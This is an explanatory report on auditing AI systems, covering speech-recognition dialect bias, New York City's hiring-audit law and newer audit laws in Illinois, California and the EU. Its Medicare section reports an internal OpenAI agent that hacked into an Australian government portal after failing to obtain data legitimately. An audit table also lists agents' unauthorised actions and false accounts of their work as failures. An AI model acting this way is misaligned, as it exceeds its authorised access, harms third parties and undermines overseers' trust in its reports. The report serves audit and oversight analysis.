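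Metzger and colleagues did not test African American English, so their results don't show what has happened to the racial gap found in 2020. The closest recent evidence comes from *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), which tested five models on 10,036 utterances by 223 African American speakers. It looked at two features of the dialect: leaving out "is" or "are" (which also confused Amazon's shopping assistant) and shortening the end of words such as "test". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. The study had no white comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

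### From scores to actions

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between predicting, recommending, deciding and carrying out a decision. A scoring model may only predict, while an agent can do all four, which changes most of what an auditor has to do.

| Technology | What the auditor tests | What counts as failure | What evidence exists | Who can repair it |
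|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring models | Scores and decisions about known people | Unequal selection or error rates | Decision records and sometimes later outcomes | The developer can retrain the model, and the deployer can often change the threshold |
| Recommendation systems | What different users see, and in what order | Some groups miss job or housing advertisements, or harmful posts spread | Platform logs, scripted accounts and donated data | Usually only the platform |
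| Chatbots | Replies to almost any request | False or harmful answers, or worse answers for some users | Conversations and repeated scenario tests | The model's developer, and the company that writes the instructions and filters |
| Agents | Series of actions, often in other organisations' systems | Harmful or unauthorised actions, or false accounts of the work | Action logs, and records kept by the systems the agent reached | The developer, the company running the agent, and the owner of any system it reached |

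*How the auditor's task differs between technologies.*

A product can belong in several rows. An agent that ranks job candidates, answers their questions and books interviews can have unequal selection rates, give false answers and send messages that nobody authorised. An auditor who calculated only its selection rates would miss the other two failures.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the Australian government's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI used the agent internally, and it lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it hacked into the portal after failing to get non-public data from a government institute.

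OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said much the same but added "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

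| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after reviewing billions of test and training runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
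| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |

*How long it took for the news to reach someone who could act.*

The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

A chatbot audit would probably not have covered this incident, because it samples conversations with users, and the Australians whose government the agent hacked were not using it. An audit of OpenAI's public products would also have missed the agent, which was internal. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that audits should cover internal use, because a model can do harm even if its developer never releases it.

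From the first day, the agent's action log probably contained the evidence needed to detect the breach, but OpenAI seems not to have noticed it for weeks. OpenAI could restrain the agent, but only the Australian agency could fix the hole in the portal, and it didn't know about the hole until OpenAI told it. The 29 days between OpenAI's record of the breach and its email are therefore harder to excuse than the 54 days before that.

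### How fast the work grows

Auditing one scoring tool for five groups takes five checks. Auditing a chatbot with twenty uses and ten languages for the same five groups takes 20 × 10 × 5, or 1,000 checks. If the developer releases a new version every month, that becomes 12,000 checks a year. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure for each check, so each release would need about 300,000 scored conversations.

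This calculation overestimates the work, because auditors can skip many combinations. For example, they could test all twenty uses in the main language (100 checks) and only the three riskiest uses in the other nine languages (135 checks), for a total of 235 checks instead of 1,000.

The shortcut is safe only if combining traits causes no extra errors. Mojarad and Tang tested this for their two dialect features and found that the effects on errors simply added up when a speaker used both, though they couldn't rule out a moderate extra effect. In the 2020 study, however, the error rate was 0.17 for white women, 0.21 for white men and 0.30 for Black women. If the effects of race and sex had simply added up, the rate for Black men would have been 0.34, but it was 0.41. An auditor who estimated that rate from the other three groups would have underestimated it.

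### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a very thorough audit at the start doesn't remove the need for later ones. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on it that changing it is difficult and expensive.

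Whisper partly fits this description. Researchers documented its invented text only after its release, and other companies have since built products on the model and trained other models on its output. But the dilemma is less severe for software than for a road network. OpenAI's updates apparently removed most of the known inventions within months. Because Whisper's weights are public, outsiders can attempt repairs too. Aparin and colleagues edited the activations of large-v3, which cut the share of non-speech recordings for which it wrote text from 86.88% to 27.33%, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

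An update to OpenAI's service doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded, or models that other developers have trained on transcripts from the old version. So it makes sense to audit a product before release, when problems are easier to fix, and again once there is evidence from real use.

### The case against a growing need

Some critics would say that harms follow the use of a system and not the technique behind it, which is a good argument for keeping the same standards when technology changes but a weaker one for keeping the same tests. A rejected applicant suffers the same loss whether a formula or a chatbot made the decision, and the same selection rates can reveal discrimination by either. Breaking into a government website was wrong long before agents existed. But Whisper did the same job as the speech-to-text systems from 2020 and still had a fault that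 the usual measure hid.

Auditors can often reuse old tests, which lets them see whether things have improved. Mojarad and Tang used an expanded version of the African American speech collection from the 2020 study, and the word error rate still reveals gaps between accents. The paired test is decades older and works on language models. But a well-known test becomes less useful once developers train their systems to do well on it, which is why Metzger and colleagues chose recordings that none of the 16 systems' developers had used for evaluation. Auditors should keep the old tests and add new ones, which takes more work than reuse alone but much less than starting again each time. For speech recognition, Mei and colleagues recommend reporting invented text alongside the word error rate.

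Having AI do much of the testing is the most promising way to limit the work. An automated auditor such as Petri can easily run 1,000 checks. People alone could not have carried out OpenAI's review of billions of runs.

But automation helps less with deciding what counts as a failure, confirming doubtful cases and getting someone to act. Mei and colleagues tried using generative AI to identify invented text, but they left the results out of their paper and identified cases by hand. Today's models would probably do better. In the Medicare case, though, OpenAI took four weeks to tell the agency about the breach after it was found. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce some auditing costs but not eliminate them.

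These objections show that the need for human work grows much more slowly than the number of possible checks, but not that it stops growing. The need could fall for a company that keeps using one stable scoring tool, because the company can automate its existing tests. It is likely to grow fastest for agents, because each new tool or permission lets an agent affect more people who never chose to use it.

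### What should trigger a new audit

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of an advanced AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as company governance, at regular intervals, and would also respond to events such as new releases and serious incidents.

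For most deployed systems, any of these changes should prompt at least a partial new audit:

- The developer replaces the model or releases a new version.
- Someone changes the threshold, instructions, filters or other important settings.
- The product adopts a different technique, such as generating text instead of choosing from fixed answers.
- The deployer uses the system for a new purpose, or relies on it more heavily in decisions.
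- The system starts to affect different people, such as speakers of another language.
- An agent gets a new tool, wider permissions or access to the internet.
- A supplier changes a component, or the company changes supplier.
- The system causes serious harm, or researchers discover a new kind of failure in a similar product.
- The model learns to recognise the old tests, or its developer trains it on them.

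The size of the new audit should depend on what changed. After a small change to a threshold, it may be enough to rerun the tests of selection and error rates, which can take less than a day if the company has kept its data and code. A new technique, purpose or permission requires a new list of possible harms, because the old tests were designed to find other failures.

Deployers also need a way to learn about these changes. A hospital that buys a transcription tool may not know which speech model it uses or when the vendor replaces it. The contract should require the vendor to give notice before any such change. The hospital can also run the same few recordings through the tool every week, including silence and speech from patients with aphasia, and ask the vendor what has changed if the transcripts differ.

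## Laws that require audits and what they have produced

A hospital can require a vendor by contract to give notice of changes, but a job applicant has no contract with the company that makes the screening software. Some legislators have therefore required audits by law. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers hire and promote people, was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms and has the longest record.

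### What New York City's law requires

The city passed the law in December 2021, and it took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to offer one only if another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability.

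The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors don't need a licence, but they must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. The employer still chooses and pays them, so these are commissioned audits. Cen and Alur point out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

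The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose audit finds a ratio of 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool without violating this law. The city can fine an employer $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for failing to audit or publish, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law doesn't specify whether violations are counted by tool, applicant or job posting.

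Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers license the same software. The first bases 40% of each decision on the software's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on experience. The second bases 30% on the score, 35% on the interview and 35% on experience. Only the first needs an audit, although a biased score would hurt applicants to both. Nobody outside either company can see the weights it uses.

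### What the silence means

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may believe the law doesn't cover its use, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or decided to withhold a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether an employer is complying. They could not determine how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If 60% did, 18 audits would be a compliance rate of about 8%, but if only 5% did, it would be about 90%.

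The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every employer above a certain size to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. An employer that uses one would then have to post an audit or make a false statement, and a false statement is easier to punish than a missing audit.

The published results are also probably better than the unpublished ones. The reports that Wright and colleagues collected contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Suppose 100 employers have each audited one tool, and 30 of the tools have a ratio below 0.8. If half of the employers with good results post them, but only one in ten of those with bad results does, the public will see 35 good audits and three bad ones. About 92% of the published audits would show a passing tool, although only 70% of all the tools passed.

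Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. The fine is limited, while a published audit that shows a large gap could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer more. Wright and colleagues noted in 2024 that no federal body had offered to protect employers who publish.

### What the published audits contain

For a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted an audit.

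In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. If every audit had 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, about 56% of audits would have at least one below 0.8. Some of these low ratios will come from small groups and mean little, so neither percentage is a good estimate of how many tools discriminate.

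Missing data make the ratios even less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change the ratios by assuming that they all belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, but another 50 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If the tool selected all 50 of these women, the ratio would be 1.27.

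By this method, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28%. Many of the audits therefore can't rule out bias, though these numbers don't show that the tools are biased.

Some audits used invented data instead of real decisions. The law allows this "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the result did not measure how the tool treats real people. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

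The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of HireVue tools that seem to share results from the same analyses. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but a reader can't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. A combined ratio can also hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did at pymetrics.

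The median test for scoring tools has a similar weakness. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit will report a ratio of 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

Auditors didn't agree on how to calculate an impact ratio. Under the law's definition, no ratio can be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that was, usually because auditors differed on which groups could count as the most selected. Some employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the public record of the earlier results.

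Some auditors and vendors made broad claims about what the audits proved. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

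The law has given the public figures about hiring software that were rarely available before, and it has created work for at least 11 audit organisations. But Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law may have led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether this helps applicants depends on how fairly recruiters decide without the software, and the law doesn't require audits of their decisions.

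### What enforcement has changed

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases. They had not established that all 17 were violations, but a few borderline cases would not explain the difference. City staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

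The city had relied on complaints, which is a poor way to enforce this law because few applicants know that software rejected them. Those who did complain might not have reached the right office. When the state's auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 hotline, 75% went to the wrong place. The low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers broke the law. The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints, staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

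DCWP's enforcement has since become more aggressive in general. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes early cases about hidden fees, delivery workers' pay and employment agencies that charged job seekers illegal fees. In one case, the city won more than $2.2 million in penalties. None of these cases was about Local Law 144.

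WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the agency had more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, whose early priorities include algorithmic decision-making. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees. The city is therefore in a much better position to enforce the audit law than it was in 2024, but there is little sign yet that it has fined anyone for breaking it. The law firms that predict a crackdown have a financial interest in saying so, because they sell advice on how to prepare for one.

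### The legal standing of the four-fifths rule

An employer with a ratio below 0.8 faces more legal risk under federal law than under Local Law 144. The Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that an employment practice can be illegal because of its effects, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Congress wrote this principle, known as disparate impact, into the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under that act, an applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

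The number 0.8 isn't in the act. It comes from the federal guidelines and is not the legal test for discrimination.

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Its rationale is that employers who fear such lawsuits feel pressure to balance their workforce by race, which is itself discrimination. Defenders of disparate-impact liability reply that intent is often impossible to prove, and that the job-relatedness defence already protects employers with a good reason for a test. Their argument seems especially strong for software, because a developer can build a discriminatory model unintentionally and an employer can use it unknowingly.

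An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. But they are less likely to get help from federal agencies, and a single applicant rarely has the records needed to calculate an impact ratio. If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, as it has proposed, the four-fifths rule will lose its main official source, but the statutory claim will remain, so auditors should keep calculating the ratio.

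### How the newer schemes compare

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, 2026 act | California, SB 813 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since July 2023 | Audits from January 2028 | Criteria due by January 2028 | From December 2027 |
| Who must be audited | Employers that rely mainly on a hiring tool | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Providers of high-risk systems |
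| Who may audit | Anyone without a financial stake | A competent outsider without a financial stake | Organisations the state designates | Usually the provider itself |
| Who pays | Employer | Developer | The assessed company may pay, at market rates | Provider |
| Who sees the result | The public, in summary | The public and the state, with redactions | The act doesn't require publication | Regulators, on request |
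| What follows a failure | Nothing under this law | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Nothing automatic, but a court may consider the audit | The provider may not sell the system, and may face fines |

*Four schemes compared by the same questions.*

Illinois is the first US state to require annual audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York already required such companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but did not require them to let an outsider check their compliance, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains.

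The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has stricter rules on independence and access than New York City's law. The developer and the auditor may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest.

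Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The act also allows redactions in the copies sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity. Officials may therefore have to judge a company without seeing the most sensitive findings.

The audit also checks only whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on "catastrophic risk", which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. A model that rejects qualified women for jobs is outside this definition. Even for catastrophic risks, the developer writes its own safety framework and sets its own risk thresholds, so an auditor could correctly report that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was weak.

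The act's incident rules leave similar gaps. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have counted as one, because it apparently injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and involved no known attempt to deceive OpenAI.

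Illinois avoids the problem of null compliance better than New York City does. From January 2027, each covered developer must file an annual disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Anyone can then check whether each company on the list has posted an audit. A company could still wrongly decide that it is exempt, but computing power and revenue are much easier to verify than the weight a recruiter gives to a score.

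California chose to regulate auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations will assess AI systems for companies that request it. They must report annually to the state on their methods and funding, but not on their findings. In a later lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited is relevant but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to volunteer, though it may appeal most to those that expect a good result.

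The second law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits, which SB 813 defines as checks of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under that definition, a researcher who tests a product independently, as the Gender Shades team did, would not need to register. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the registry or refer them to the attorney general.

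Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final wording is weaker because an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has much the same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating for a job.

The EU AI Act covers some uses closer to the subject of most bias audits, including hiring and credit scoring. Providers of these high-risk systems must assess whether the systems meet the act's requirements, such as those on data quality, documentation and human oversight, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial change. But Article 43 lets most providers, including the makers of hiring tools, do the assessment themselves. Only some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body. For hiring software, the act therefore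 requires an internal audit, and regulators can ask for the documents. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027.

By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Cooley, Vietnam also requires audits and independent testing of high-risk AI systems before release and after significant changes.

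The nearest deadline is set by a voluntary agreement, the White House accord of September 2026, under which leading AI companies are due to hire auditors by 31 December. A company that misses the date may lose only some goodwill. The auditors' contracts will matter more than the date, because unless they grant access to internal systems and a right to publish, the public will have little more information than it has now.

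### Whether mandates are worth it

The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones leave out the companies that most need them. A company that suspects a problem can decline to look, or look and keep the results private. A mandate also holds competitors to the same rules, so a vendor like pymetrics isn't at a disadvantage for being more open than its rivals. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, also argues in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that states have to act because the federal government is unable or unwilling to. That may justify state action, but his law doesn't require any company to have an audit.

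Cost is a weak objection to the Illinois law. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a fairly thorough audit of an advanced AI company costs about $1 million or more. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum fine for a first violation is also $1 million, so a company might save nothing by complying. The higher fine for repeat violations and the embarrassment of being caught are better reasons to comply.

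The objection has more force for a small employer in New York City, which may have to pay for an audit of software it licensed and can't inspect. It would make more sense for the vendor to commission one thorough audit and for each employer to add its own selection rates. A state or national government could require this more easily than New York City, which has authority over local employers but not over vendors based elsewhere.

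Companies also worry about what an audit might reveal. Cooley warns that a report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, exposing problems this way is partly the purpose of an audit, but the risk of exposure can make audits worse. DLA Piper recommends that employers ask lawyers to run a privileged review, which a court usually can't force them to disclose, and fix any gaps before regulators find them. This helps applicants only if the employer then repairs the tool instead of just improving the paperwork.

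The shortage of auditors is a more serious problem. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois act describes "a profession that does not exist". This is a slight exaggeration, since several firms already audit AI systems, but calculating impact ratios does little to prepare an auditor to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Many people with that expertise work, or used to work, for the companies that need auditing. But very few companies meet the act's thresholds, so Illinois needs only a handful of good teams by 2028.

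New York City's experience suggests that new demand attracts auditors, but that not all of them are likely to be good. A registry can help exclude the worst ones, but it costs money to run. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford this, but many of the small specialists who do this work now could not. To keep them, California will need to subsidise the registry or base fees on firm size.

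Critics also fear that laws will set fixed standards before anyone knows what a good audit looks like. Local Law 144 lends this some support, since its required statistics cover race and sex but not age or disability, and auditors have had little reason to go beyond them. Illinois has left its standard open by referring to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for advanced AI. California's criteria could help fill that gap, but they are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins.

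Auditors learn what works by doing audits and publishing them, so waiting for a settled standard delays that learning. Most of the faults in New York City's audits came from rules that were too loose, not too early. A random number generator counted as test data, employers decided for themselves whether the law covered them, and nobody kept the reports in one place. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require a public archive of every audit, a standard machine-readable format and tests for more groups of people. A legislature could adopt all three now without choosing an ideal fairness measure, and could require regular revision of the other requirements, as SB 813 does for California's criteria.
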